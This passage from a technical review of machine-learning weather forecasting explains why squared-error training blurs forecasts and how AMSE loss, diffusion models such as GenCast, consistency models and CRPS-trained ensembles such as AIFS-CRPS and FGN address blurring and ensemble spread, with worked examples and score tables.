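The bias can't explain why that ensemble's spread shrank during the first 24 hours. The IFS perturbations include fast-growing singular vectors, but Pangu-Weather damped them at first. Bülte and colleagues suggest that past-state differences grew faster because they are larger in scale. We would expect a model that blurs to damp small scales. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) found no physically consistent butterfly effect in any model they tested, but whether blur also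 explains that result is a separate question.

The statistical methods had the best calibration, and for 2-metre temperature they beat IFS ENS up to about day 5. They can do this because they learn the size of the total error, whatever its source. But they treat each grid point separately, so a river forecaster would need another method to link the points into maps.

### Changing the loss

Subich and colleagues argue that sharpness and ensemble design are different problems. Physics-based models produce a sharp single forecast first, and the ensemble comes from running them many times. To do the same with a learned model, they rewrote the squared error at each wavenumber as

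(√P_f − √P_o)² + 2 √(P_f P_o) (1 − C)

The first term is the error in amplitude. The second depends on coherence, and so on whether features are in the right place, but it also contains the forecast's own power, so a model can reduce it by fading. Their adjusted loss, AMSE, closes that route:

(√P_f − √P_o)² + 2 max(P_f, P_o) (1 − C)

At a scale where the coherence is 0.6 and the real amplitude is 1, the squared-error loss is 0.80 for a forecast at full amplitude and 0.64 for one at amplitude 0.6, so reducing the amplitude lowers the loss. Under AMSE, the losses are 0.80 and 0.96, and full amplitude gives the lowest loss at any coherence.

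The team fine-tuned GraphCast with this loss, first on single-step forecasts and then on forecasts of up to 12 steps. Fine-tuning took 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a similar model from scratch. In tests on 2022, tropical cyclones in five-day forecasts no longer showed the original model's growing bias toward weak storms. They were about as intense as those in ECMWF's analyses, which are themselves somewhat too weak. Strong surface winds also became more realistic. Errors in cyclone position didn't change, since large-scale winds steer the storms and GraphCast already predicted those winds well.

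The paper reports that effective resolution improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres, and *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* calls this a larger gain than any change of architecture has produced. But the two figures are defined differently. The 1,250-kilometre figure is the scale at which the original model has lost a quarter of its energy. The adjusted model never loses energy in that way at fine scales, so the 160-kilometre figure is the scale at which it begins to have too much. The improvement is real, but the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure it.

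The team used the lagged ensemble of Brenowitz and colleagues to test whether the model's spread had improved. They also fine-tuned GraphCast on the same schedule with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. The table gives the CRPS at 7.5 days.

| Fine-tuning | 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²) | 850 hPa temperature (°C) | 700 hPa humidity (g/kg) | 850 hPa west–east wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
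| None | 162.5 | 1.003 | 0.652 | 1.904 |
| Squared error | 155.7 | 0.949 | 0.652 | 1.886 |
| Absolute error | 155.4 | 0.947 | 0.624 | 1.859 |
| AMSE, 12 steps | 153.3 | 0.935 | 0.634 | 1.882 |
| AMSE, 1 step only | 186.2 | 1.078 | 0.721 | 2.115 |

For geopotential, about three quarters of the improvement over the original model came from the extra training and the rest from the new loss. Training with absolute error worked better than training with AMSE for humidity and wind, although the forecasts were still too smooth. Restoring detail evidently improves the look of the maps and the strength of storms more than it improves the probabilities at single points.

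AMSE seems to weaken the link between multi-step training and lost spread. The one-step and 12-step versions trained with AMSE had similar ratios of spread to error at long lead times for most variables, whereas SFNO's spread kept falling as its training rollouts grew longer. This suggests that squared error causes much of the loss of spread, and that long training rollouts are not harmful in themselves.

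The method works less well for precipitation, where the CRPS got worse at short lead times. Rain is patchy and never negative, so the waves that make up a rain field aren't roughly independent and normally distributed, which is the case the loss suits. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) reports that, in a kilometre-scale model of the UK, a version of AMSE recovered only some of the variance that squared error had removed. A loss based on wavelets, which are short waves confined to one area, came closer to the reference, especially for wind and rain.

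The adjusted GraphCast still gives only one forecast for each starting state. In the four-town example, it would put a full-strength storm at one town and be wrong three times in four. Perturbing the starting state could move the storm from town to town, but if the outcome depends on detail too fine for the grid, only a model with some randomness of its own can represent all four possibilities.

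## Ensembles from diffusion models

Diffusion models such as GenCast supply the randomness that models trained on squared error lack.

### How diffusion works

Training begins with real weather. For some past date, let X stand for the current weather and Z for the change over the next 12 hours, scaled so that each variable has a variance of 1. The training program adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ to Z. A network called the denoiser, D, then tries to recover Z from the noisy version, the current weather and the noise level. Its loss is

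average of λ(σ) · w · ( D(Z + ε; X, σ) − Z )²

where the average runs over dates, grid points, variables and draws of noise. The weight w depends on the variable and the area of the grid cell, and λ(σ) balances the noise levels against one another. The noise ranges from barely noticeable to so strong that it drowns out Z.

This is still a squared error, so the best denoiser still returns an average:

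D(Z + ε; X, σ) = E[Z | Z + ε, X]

But it averages only over outcomes that fit both the current weather and the noisy version of Z. When the noise is strong, almost every possible outcome fits, so the result is the usual blurred forecast. As the noise weakens, only outcomes very close to Z still fit, and the result becomes sharp.

To make a forecast, the sampler starts with a candidate z that is pure noise and lowers the noise level in steps. At each step it moves the candidate part of the way towards the denoiser's estimate. In the simplest version,

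z_new = D + (σ_new / σ) · (z − D)

so halving the noise level halves the distance between the candidate and the estimate. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the cleaner candidate.

In the four-town example, a storm adds 20 metres per second at one of four equally likely towns, and the best denoiser has an exact formula. The probability of a storm at town k is proportional to exp(20 z_k / σ²), and the estimate for that town is 20 times this probability. The table shows how one draw of noise changes over three steps, without scaling the winds.

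| Noise level σ | Candidate at the four towns (m/s) | Denoiser's estimate (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, 0, −50, 30 | 5.8, 4.8, 4.3, 5.1 |
| 10 | 15, 4, −1, 8 | 14.7, 1.6, 0.6, 3.2 |
| 5 | 15, 3, 0, 5 | 20.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| 0 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | |

The first estimate is close to 5 metres per second everywhere, which is the forecast with the lowest squared error. It is slightly higher at the first town, where the noise happened to be highest. This difference grows as the noise level falls, until the candidate has a full-strength storm there and nothing elsewhere. Across many draws, each town gets the storm a quarter of the time.

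The formula also shows why sampling takes many steps, which makes it slow. A single step from σ = 100 to zero would set the candidate equal to the first estimate, which is the blurred average again.

### GenCast's 12-hour step

For each step, GenCast draws noise for every variable at every grid point. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reports that noise spread evenly over the sphere works better than independent noise at each grid point, which doesn't account for the crowding of points towards the poles.

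The denoiser takes the noisy candidate, the noise level and the two most recent weather states as input. Its first part transfers these from the grid to a mesh of 41,162 points covering the globe. Sixteen transformer layers then pass information between mesh points up to 32 links apart, and the last part transfers the result back to the grid.

The sampler lowers the noise level in 20 steps, adding a little fresh noise as it goes. Its rule is more accurate than the one in the example and runs the denoiser twice at every step except the last, for a total of 2 × 19 + 1 = 39 runs (not the 50 assumed in the comparison with OmniCast). GenCast then undoes the scaling and adds the resulting change to the current state, except for precipitation, where it generates the amount itself.

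A 15-day forecast has 30 steps, each with new noise, and needs 1,170 runs of the denoiser. These runs take about eight minutes on one of Google's TPUv5 chips, or 0.4 seconds each. Members don't depend on each other, so fifty chips can produce a fifty-member ensemble in the same eight minutes, while a single chip would need nearly seven hours. A deterministic model with the same network would need only 30 runs.

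Training took about five days on 32 chips. The developers trained the network on a coarse one-degree grid for 2 million updates, then on the full 0.25-degree grid for another 64,000. Each training example covered a single 12-hour step.

### The test against IFS ENS

Price and colleagues compared fifty-member ensembles from GenCast and IFS ENS over 2019. They calculated the CRPS for 1,320 combinations of variable, pressure level and lead time. In the version published in *Nature* in December 2024, GenCast was significantly better on 97.2% of them, and on 99.6% of those with lead times beyond 36 hours.

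The 97.4% figure comes from the preprint by Price and colleagues, in which GenCast's members started from slightly different states, based on the spread of ERA5's own ensemble of analyses. In the *Nature* version, they all start from the same ERA5 analysis. The difference probably matters little, since the developers of another diffusion model cite an effect on skill of less than 1%.

Both percentages measure how often GenCast was better, not by how much. Its largest improvements in CRPS were between 10% and 30% and came mostly in the first three to five days. The 1,320 combinations are also not independent, because a model that forecasts temperature well at one level usually does so at the next. GenCast's ensemble mean had significantly lower error on 78% of the combinations.

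GenCast also did better than IFS ENS on quantities that depend on many places at once. One to four days ahead, its average tropical cyclone track was about as accurate as the IFS ENS track at a lead time 12 hours shorter. For the combined output of groups of wind farms, its CRPS was about 20% better in the first two days. The wind farm test used winds at 10 metres and an idealised turbine, although most turbines are closer to 100 metres tall.

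These results describe the competition among forecasting models from 2023 to 2025. In 2019, the IFS ENS ran on a 0.2-degree grid, which ECMWF refined to 0.1 degrees in mid-2023. FGN has since outperformed GenCast.

Part of GenCast's advantage over IFS ENS comes from its network and training data rather than from diffusion. Price and colleagues also trained a deterministic model with nearly the same network, using squared error on single 12-hour steps, and made an ensemble by perturbing its starting states. This ensemble had a CRPS better than or competitive with IFS ENS on 82% of the combinations. But GenCast beat the deterministic model's ensemble on 99%, and that ensemble had far too little spread.

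The difference was greatest for maximum values over an area, where the twin was competitive with or better than IFS ENS in only 50% of cases, while GenCast was better in 97.6%. Blur would have this effect, since averaging flattens peaks. A better choice of perturbations might have helped the twin, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of diffusion.

### Whether sampling steadies a rollout

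If GenCast's samples resemble real weather, as Parthipan and colleagues suggest, they should be safer inputs for the next step than blurred forecasts.

GenCast provides limited evidence that sampling keeps a rollout steady. Its members are as detailed at day 15 as at day 1, but its deterministic twin also completed all 30 steps and was no blurrier at the end than at the start. Sampling is therefore not necessary for a steady 15-day rollout with 12-hour steps. It does not guarantee one either, as the failed rollouts of Parthipan and colleagues' short-step ocean models show.

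Vicens-Miquel, McGovern and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Rollouts as a Stabilization Mechanism for Long-Horizon Environmental Forecasting*, tested the idea on two simpler problems. For each problem, the diffusion and deterministic models had the same basic network and inputs. One pair predicted water levels at three tide gauges in Texas, in 12-hour steps out to ten days, using only recent water levels. The other pair predicted rainfall over three regions of the United States, in one-hour steps out to 12 hours. The rainfall models also received a forecast from a physics-based model at every step.

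At the tide gauges, the diffusion forecasts had little or no advantage over the deterministic ones at first, but their advantage grew with lead time. By day 10 it was largest at Rockport, where the deterministic forecasts had deteriorated most, and smallest at Bob Hall Pier. This is partly because any forecast that stays within a normal range will have a much smaller error than one that drifts far outside it.

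Forecasts with lower error still did not reproduce events realistically. Two days ahead at Rockport, both models missed most of the actual rises and falls in water level, and the diffusion forecast only stayed within bounds. Neither model had any information about the coming weather, which causes many of these changes.

At Bob Hall Pier, the diffusion forecasts shrank towards typical water levels even more than the deterministic ones. Single draws from the right distribution wouldn't shrink like this, because they should vary about as much as past water levels when there is little information to narrow them down. Either the network had not learned the distribution, or the forecasts were averages of several draws.

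The rainfall results were better. In the Washington, D.C. and Oregon regions, diffusion kept rain areas more coherent and identified more of the places where rain fell. Average error improved less, and in the Oklahoma region it hardly changed. The physics-based forecasts presumably helped by continually supplying new information. The study supports a stabilising effect, but it used only three sites per problem and somewhat different loss functions for the two kinds of model, and it does not show how large the effect would be in a global model.

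GenCast falls between these two cases. Its input covers the global atmosphere, so it can forecast the winds that the tide-gauge models lack, but it receives no new weather information after the forecast starts.

### Predicting the mean first

Large weather systems are nearly predictable a day ahead, so much of a diffusion model's training goes into learning what a deterministic model could learn with less compute. In *ArchesWeatherGen*, Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore first train four deterministic networks on squared error and average their 24-hour forecasts. A generative model then learns the difference between this average and the real state. Each ensemble member is the average plus one sampled difference, and the rollout continues from that state.

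The generative model uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion that mixes data and noise in a straight line. For a remainder r, noise ε and a number s between 0 and 1, the noisy version is

z(s) = (1 − s) · r + s · ε

The network learns to recover r, and sampling takes 25 steps from s = 1 down to s = 0.

ArchesWeatherGen needed about a twentieth of GenCast's training compute, partly because its 1.5-degree grid has only 1/36 as many points. Its CRPS was on average 5.3% better than IFS ENS's. It was worse than a one-degree version of GenCast in the first three days, slightly better after day 4, and about level with the full-resolution GenCast by days 9 and 10. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) describes another network that adds fine detail to ArchesWeatherGen's output, and finds skill comparable to GenCast's at 7 to 10 days.

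Designs of this kind tend to produce too little spread because the mean model fits its training data too closely. Training minimizes the mean model's errors on the training dates, so its errors on new dates are usually larger. The generative model therefore learns from residuals that are smaller than those it needs to generate for new forecasts.

The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let μ(x) be the mean model's forecast from starting state x, y the real outcome and r = y − μ(x) the remainder. Write M_train for the average of r² over the training dates and M_test for its average over new dates. Suppose the generative model copies the training remainders perfectly and that, for any starting state, they average zero. For a large ensemble,

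spread² = M_train

The sampled remainders cancel out in the ensemble mean, which leaves μ(x), so

error² = M_test

spread-skill ratio = √(M_train / M_test)

If the mean model's typical error is 0.8 degrees on training dates and 1 degree on new ones, the ratio of ensemble spread to error is √(0.64 / 1) = 0.8. The ensemble is underdispersive even though the generative model has learned its training data perfectly.

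*Mind the Residual Gap* (Kim, Dean and Soma, 2026) derives this result and tests it on downscaling, which adds fine detail to a coarse map. Its models turn ERA5 winds in the stratosphere over the northeastern United States into the finer winds of a regional analysis. The mean model overfitted, with an average squared remainder of 0.55 on training dates and 4.29 on test dates. The formula therefore gives a ratio of √(0.55 / 4.29) ≈ 0.36. The measured ratio for CorrDiff, an existing mean-plus-remainder model, was 0.32.

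The remedy, ReMatch, keeps one year of data out of the mean model's training. It then replaces each training remainder with a blend of remainders from dates in the held-out year with similar large-scale winds. This raised the average squared remainder in training from 0.55 to 2.19. The table compares 12-member ensembles from ReMatch and other methods.

| Method | RMSE | CRPS | Spread-skill ratio |
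|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without a separate mean model | 1.86 | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| CorrDiff | 1.83 | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| CorrDiff with an uncertainty estimate as input | 1.86 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning, adapted from Couairon and colleagues | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.65 |
| ReMatch, same type of mean model | 1.81 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| ReMatch, stronger mean model | 1.72 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

ReMatch roughly doubled CorrDiff's ratio, which supports the explanation that mismatched remainders cause underdispersion. However, when both methods used the same type of mean model, the simpler fine-tuning matched ReMatch on spread and had a slightly better CRPS but a higher RMSE. The diffusion model with no mean stage was also underdispersive, so there must be other causes, possibly including overfitting in the generative network itself.

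The problem is much milder in ArchesWeatherGen, whose mean model had errors only a few percent higher on new dates than on training dates. To correct for this, Couairon and colleagues fine-tuned the generative model on data from 2019, which the mean model had not been trained on, and multiplied the sampler's starting noise by 1.05, an increase that roughly matches the amount of overfitting. The resulting ensemble was very slightly underdispersive.

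A baseline version without these remedies had a ratio of 0.7 at 24 hours, rising to 0.88 by day 10. Couairon and colleagues attribute the missing spread in such designs mainly to overfitting, but by the formula, an error 5% higher on new dates would lower the ratio only to about 0.95. The baseline also used an older form of diffusion instead of flow matching, which may account for much of the rest of the shortfall.

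Holding out more years would give the generative model more realistic residuals to train on, but would leave fewer years for training the mean model. GenCast avoids this trade-off because it generates the difference from the current weather instead of from a fitted forecast, so overfitting can't shrink the differences in its training data.

### One network call per step

Long forecasts take a lot of compute because each step needs 39 network calls, and multi-step training takes even more. Training on an eight-step rollout would require backpropagating through 312 calls for each ensemble member, which Couairon and colleagues call impracticable if done in the straightforward way. Two ways to avoid this are to use a replay buffer, as Xaurora does, and to reduce the number of calls.

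*Swift* (Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi, 2025) uses a consistency model, which needs one call per forecast step. A diffusion sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way follows a fixed path from each draw of noise to a finished state. A consistency model is trained to jump from any point on that path to its end. In the four-town example, it would go from the first row of the table to the last in one call.

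Two conditions make this possible. At zero noise, the network has to return its input unchanged:

f(z, 0) = z

And for two neighbouring points on the same path, it has to give the same answer:

f(z, σ) = f(z′, σ′)

The first condition fixes the model's output at the end of the path, and training on the second extends it back, point by point, to pure noise. Swift learns this directly from weather data, without needing a previously trained diffusion model to imitate.

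Swift's 1.4-degree grid is much coarser than GenCast's, and the model can take steps of 6, 12 or 24 hours. Swift needs 1/39 as many network calls as the diffusion model that Stock and colleagues trained for comparison. They measured a speed-up of about 30 times, from 7.6 minutes to 15 seconds per ensemble forecast. But the diffusion ensembles had 24 members and Swift's had 12, so the speed-up per member may be closer to 15 times.

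Swift uses only one network call per forecast step, which keeps the compute for multi-step training manageable. After the initial training, Stock and colleagues fine-tuned it on rollouts that grew from one step to eight. For each example, the model made two forecasts from different noise, and the loss was their fair CRPS at the last step.

Fine-tuning made the rollouts considerably more stable and improved the scores. In 15-day forecasts for 2020, Swift was competitive with IFS ENS for most variables, though slightly behind GenCast. The ensemble remained underdispersive; fine-tuning improved the spread at longer lead times but made it worse in the first four days, which Stock and colleagues think a different learning-rate schedule could fix.

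Swift also ran stably for 75 days with 24-hour steps. Its temperatures followed the seasonal warming and cooling of each hemisphere, but the swing was slightly too small. The long runs were compared with ERA5 only qualitatively, so they are evidence of stability but not of skill. *Tyche* (2026) describes a newer one-step model based on flow matching.

During fine-tuning, Swift takes noise as an input and trains on the CRPS of its forecasts, so its loss no longer involves removing noise. FGN trains this way from the start.

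## Ensembles trained on the ranked probability score

A network that takes noise as an input can learn to produce an ensemble directly, without learning to remove noise, if it is trained on a score computed from several of its forecasts together, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The trained model then needs only one network pass per step. ECMWF, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have all built ensembles this way.

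### Training on a few members

For each training date, the program runs the network a few times from the same starting state, with different random noise each time. It computes the CRPS of this small ensemble against the analysis and backpropagates the error through all the runs to adjust the weights they share. Each date has only one outcome, so the network can learn the right spread only from many dates.

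With two members, x₁ and x₂, and an observed value y, the fair CRPS is

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first two terms reward members for being close to the observation, and the last rewards them for being far apart. If the observation lies between the members, the terms cancel and the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the distance from the observation to the nearer member.

Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the members come from a normal distribution with the right mean but standard deviation s. The average fair CRPS is then

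√(2/π) · ( √(1 + s²) − s/√2 )

| Standard deviation of members | Average distance to observation | Half the average distance between members | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 |

A network that ignores its noise has no spread and gets the worst score in the table. Adding spread moves the members away from the observation on average, but up to s = 1 the last term improves the score by more than this worsens it. If the program instead scored each member separately by squared error, nothing would offset the added distance, and the network would learn to ignore the noise.

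The ordinary CRPS understates the distance between members, so in the same example a two-member ensemble trained on it would score best at s = 0.38, or 38% of the correct spread. With 16 members, the best value is s = 0.89. Training more members takes more memory and computing, so developers who want to use only two need a score close to the fair one.

### The weakness of the fair score

The fair CRPS can ignore a bad member completely. Suppose that N − 1 members equal the observation and the last one misses it by a distance d. The average distance to the observation is d/N. In the double sum over pairs, the stray member appears with each of the others twice, so the sum is 2(N − 1)d. The score is therefore

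d/N − 2(N − 1)d / (2N(N − 1)) = d/N − d/N = 0

The result is zero for any d, so this training case does nothing to pull the stray member back.

A network can't exploit this systematically, because it doesn't know the observation in advance, but training could become unstable. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS* that networks usually train with low-precision numbers, whose coarse rounding makes exact matches more likely.

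Their remedy for AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's first model of this kind, is the almost fair CRPS:

afCRPS = α · fair CRPS + (1 − α) · ordinary CRPS

= (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1 − ε)/(2N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, with ε = (1 − α)/N

They set α to 0.95. With two members, a stray one now adds 0.0125d to the score, so a miss of 40 degrees adds half a degree. This penalty is small but never vanishes. The setting also slightly favours too little spread. In the normal-distribution example, the best s falls from 1 to 0.95.

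The program also computes the score in a rearranged form, as a sum over pairs of members of

|xᵢ − y| + |xⱼ − y| − (1 − ε)|xᵢ − xⱼ|

No pair of members can contribute a negative amount to the score, because the distance between two members is never more than the sum of their distances to the observation. Adding up the contributions pair by pair avoids subtracting two large totals in low precision.

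NVIDIA's *FourCastNet 3* reports occasional instabilities with the fair CRPS, but only early in training. Its developers therefore started with the ordinary score and 16 members, then switched to the fair score and a smaller ensemble. FGN trains on the plain fair CRPS with two members from the start, so training can succeed despite the weakness.

### AIFS-CRPS and AIFS ENS

AIFS-CRPS has 229 million weights and makes forecasts in six-hour steps. At each step it draws independent noise for every point on a coarse internal grid. A small network uses this noise to adjust the main network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a standard range.

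Training started with 300,000 updates on single steps and 60,000 on two-step rollouts. About 45,000 more updates used rollouts that grew to 12 steps, or 72 hours. Fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses followed. The 0.25-degree version used two ensemble members and took about a week to train on 128 GPUs. A one-degree version used four members and took about four days on 64 GPUs.

Members of AIFS-CRPS showed no visible blurring at day 10, unlike forecasts from the deterministic AIFS, which was trained with squared error on equally long rollouts. Evidently, a model trained on long rollouts can still produce sharp maps if the loss doesn't reward averaging.

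Lang and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from AIFS-CRPS and IFS ENS from February to September 2024. Both ensembles started from the same perturbed states. AIFS-CRPS scored 5% to 20% better for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, but was often worse at 100 hPa and above, where errors had little weight in the loss. Its precipitation forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards the end of the forecast range, probably because the ensemble had too little spread. Outside the tropics, its spread in 500 hPa height was too large and matched the error less closely than the spread in IFS ENS did.

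The 0.25-degree version takes about four minutes on one GPU to produce each member of a 15-day forecast. ECMWF made the system operational as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025. Every member, including the control, includes random noise. The control differs from the others only in that it starts from the unperturbed analysis.

On 16 and 17 April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. AIFS ENS and IFS ENS both gave early signs of an extreme event, but both underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS by more. Lang and Magnusson suggest that its coarser grid is one reason. During a heatwave in France on 30 April, AIFS ENS came closer to the observed temperatures than IFS ENS, and it had forecast higher temperatures than IFS ENS from about a week ahead.

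### How FGN works

FGN, which Google DeepMind presented in June 2025, consists of four separately trained networks of about 180 million weights each, compared with GenCast's 57 million. Each ensemble member uses one of these networks for its whole forecast, and noise within that network represents chance.

The noise is only 32 numbers, drawn anew for each member at each six-hour step. FGN feeds them into the normalisation layers throughout the network and applies the same 32 numbers everywhere on the globe. Alet and colleagues interpret this as drawing a slightly different network each time:

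θ = θ* + Δ · ε

Here θ* is the network's average weights, ε is the noise, and Δ is a learned matrix that converts the noise into changes to the weights. "Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals" compares this method to how the IFS ensemble randomly varies its physics. ECMWF's scientists choose which quantities the IFS varies and by how much, whereas FGN learns this from the data.

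Each network first trained for 532,000 updates on single-step forecasts, nearly all of them on a one-degree grid. It then trained for 18,000 updates on operational analyses, with rollouts growing from one step to eight. Training each network took about three days and 490 chip-days of computing. The four networks together used about 12 times as many chip-days as GenCast, although the chips were not all of the same type.

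FGN produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one chip, about an eighth of GenCast's time, even though FGN makes twice as many steps. It needs 60 network passes, compared with GenCast's 1,170, but each pass takes longer because FGN's network is larger.

Alet and colleagues compared 56-member ensembles from the two models for 2023.

| Measure | Share of cases in which FGN was better | Average improvement |
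|---|---|---|
| CRPS at single points | 99.9% | 6.5% |
| RMSE of the ensemble mean | 100% | 5.8% |
| CRPS of area averages | 99.9% | 8.7% |
| CRPS of area maxima | 99% | 7.5% |

The largest improvement in CRPS at single points was 18%. FGN had a better CRPS than IFS ENS in 99.3% of cases, with an average improvement of 10.8%, compared with 4.7% for GenCast. FGN's probabilities were more useful than GenCast's for deciding whether to take precautions against winds so strong that they occur less than 0.01% of the time, and about as useful for heat that is just as rare.

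Part of FGN's advantage over GenCast comes from its larger size and its four networks, but a single FGN network of GenCast's size, trained only on single steps, still had a slightly better average CRPS than GenCast.

### FGN and the hurricane model in *Nature*

Alet and colleagues used a separate tracking program to find tropical cyclones in FGN's weather maps. The average track of FGN's ensemble members was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead, and the advantage stayed close to 24 hours up to day 5.5. Part of this advantage came from FGN's shorter time step, because storms are easier to track when the maps are only six hours apart. But a version of FGN with 12-hour steps still had smaller track errors than GenCast beyond day 2.

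The cyclone model that Google researchers published in *Nature* on 6 August 2026 is a separate model that builds on FGN. Alet and colleagues had already mentioned an experimental extension trained directly on cyclones, which in internal tests predicted tracks, intensities and sizes substantially better than FGN with the tracking program. TechFeed (2026) describes the *Nature* model, WeatherNext Cyclones, as a successor to GenCast that uses FGN in place of diffusion and specialises in tropical cyclones. Its forecasts have appeared on Google's Weather Lab site since June 2025, and Alet and colleagues said the extension's forecasts were available there too. In *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026), Google credits the result to its WeatherNext 2 model, which it has made open source.

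The published cyclone results therefore reflect direct training on storms as well as training on the CRPS. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a benefit of up to one extra day of warning. According to TechFeed, adding the model to the combined forecasts that the US National Hurricane Center uses would have improved track forecasts by an average of 28%, but intensity forecasts by only about 6%.

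Google DeepMind's hurricane model has also performed well in real time. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, cites figures up to early September in which its tracks were the most accurate of all publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the center's official track forecasts. Weather Lab has since added a 64-member ensemble from a newer model. *WeatherNext 3* describes hourly forecasts that draw on recent satellite observations and give surface variables on a 0.1-degree grid.

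### The objection to scoring points separately

The main objection to this kind of training is that the loss scores only marginal distributions, which don't determine the joint one.

Suppose two places always have identical weather, and the anomaly at each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One ensemble correctly gives both places the same value in each member. Another draws the two values independently. The table gives the average fair CRPS of each ensemble.

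| | Identical values in each member | Independent values |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each place | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Variance of the sum | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that the sum exceeds 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CRPS of the sum | 1.128 | 1.157 |
| CRPS of the difference | 0 | 0.330 |

These ensembles score the same at each of the two places, so training on those scores would not favor one over another. But if the anomalies were rainfall in the two halves of a river basin, and a sum above 3 meant a flood, the ensemble with independent anomalies would give a flood a quarter of its true probability.

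The CRPS of the sum gets only 2.5% worse, so the fault could easily go unnoticed in a test on small areas. The effect grows with the number of places. If each member's values were independent from place to place, the CRPS of the sum over 100 places with identical weather would be 32% higher. FGN did well on averages over regions up to 3,828 kilometres across, which are a more demanding test of whether its values vary together.

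### Shared noise

FGN addresses this objection through its design, because its loss doesn't measure joint behaviour. All 87 million numbers in a forecast map depend on the same 32 random numbers, so for a given network and starting state, the possible maps vary in only 32 independent ways, and the network can't give each place its own random value.

But shared noise does not guarantee the right pattern. In the two-place example, suppose the network has a single random number z. It could forecast z at both places, which would be correct, or z at one and −z at the other. Both forecasts have the right distribution at each place, but in the second the two values always sum to zero.

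Alet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that such a constrained network will learn how the points are related, but they suggest that this is the easiest way for it to get every point right. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so its forecasts for two places with similar weather should tend to respond to the noise in similar ways.

Training on rollouts may also help, because the weather at one place depends on the weather nearby a few hours earlier. A map with impossible combinations of values should therefore worsen the scores at single points later in the rollout. But this can't be the main reason for FGN's success, since versions trained only on single steps also captured the relationships between places well.

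Models can also produce coherent maps without shared noise. AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise at every internal grid point, and its layers spread the effect over wider areas. Alet and colleagues note that this type of noise adds a fine-scale component, which is consistent with the spurious detail ECMWF found in its own model.

The best evidence for FGN comes from its results on quantities that were not scored in its training loss. Its CRPS for wind speed, which is computed from the two wind components, was on average 4.8% better than GenCast's. For the difference in geopotential between 300 and 500 hPa, which depends on the temperature of the air in between, it was 7.8% better. Both margins shrank to 1–2% at long lead times.

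### Spectral terms in the loss

Developers can also make the loss account for how values at different locations vary together. FourCastNet 3 does this by adding a second CRPS, computed on the spherical harmonic coefficients of each map. Each coefficient measures the strength and position of one wave pattern and depends on values all over the globe.

For the two places, the sum and the difference play the role of the coefficients. The difference is always zero in reality, but in the independent ensemble it scatters around zero. The scores for the sum and the difference add up to 1.128 for the correct ensemble and 1.487 for the independent one, so the loss now favours the correct ensemble.

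NeuralGCM, an earlier Google model that combines a physics-based solver with neural networks, used similar terms for wavelengths longer than about 500 kilometres. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes that FourCastNet 3 extends these terms to all wavelengths and variables. According to *FourCastNet 3*, NeuralGCM's maps are noticeably blurred at short wavelengths. In FourCastNet 3's 15-day forecasts, the power at each wavelength stayed within about 20% of ERA5's, even at the shortest wavelengths.

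FourCastNet 3 also differs from other models in ways that could contribute to this result. Its noise consists of smooth random fields that vary over a range of distances and times, and it predicts the next state instead of the change from the current one. The developers found that predicting changes lets small artefacts pass from step to step and grow. They credit both the architecture and the loss for the realistic spectra, but give no comparison that separates their effects.

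In tests on 2020, the model's 50-member ensemble had a better CRPS than IFS ENS and came close to GenCast. A 15-day forecast took one minute on a single GPU.

Spectral terms score each coefficient separately, so they don't measure whether many waves line up, as they must to form a sharp front. Misaligned waves would often change the distribution of values at individual points, which the pointwise terms do score. Using both kinds of term therefore rules out more errors than using either alone, but not every error.

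### ECMWF's multi-scale loss

*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) illustrates the same problem with sine waves. The true wave has a fixed wavelength and a random position. The eight forecast waves also have random positions, but their fixed wavelength can differ from the true one. Over 4,000 draws, the pointwise fair CRPS was the same for every forecast wavelength, because waves with random positions have the same distribution of values at any one point, whatever their wavelength.

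Their solution is to split every map into a smooth part and a remainder, and to score the two separately. If S is the smoothing operation, the loss is

afCRPS(Sx, Sy) + afCRPS(x − Sx, y − Sy)

The smoothing takes an average of surrounding points, using weights with a standard deviation of eight grid spacings, or about 250 kilometres. In the sine-wave test, a version with three scales identified the true wavelength.

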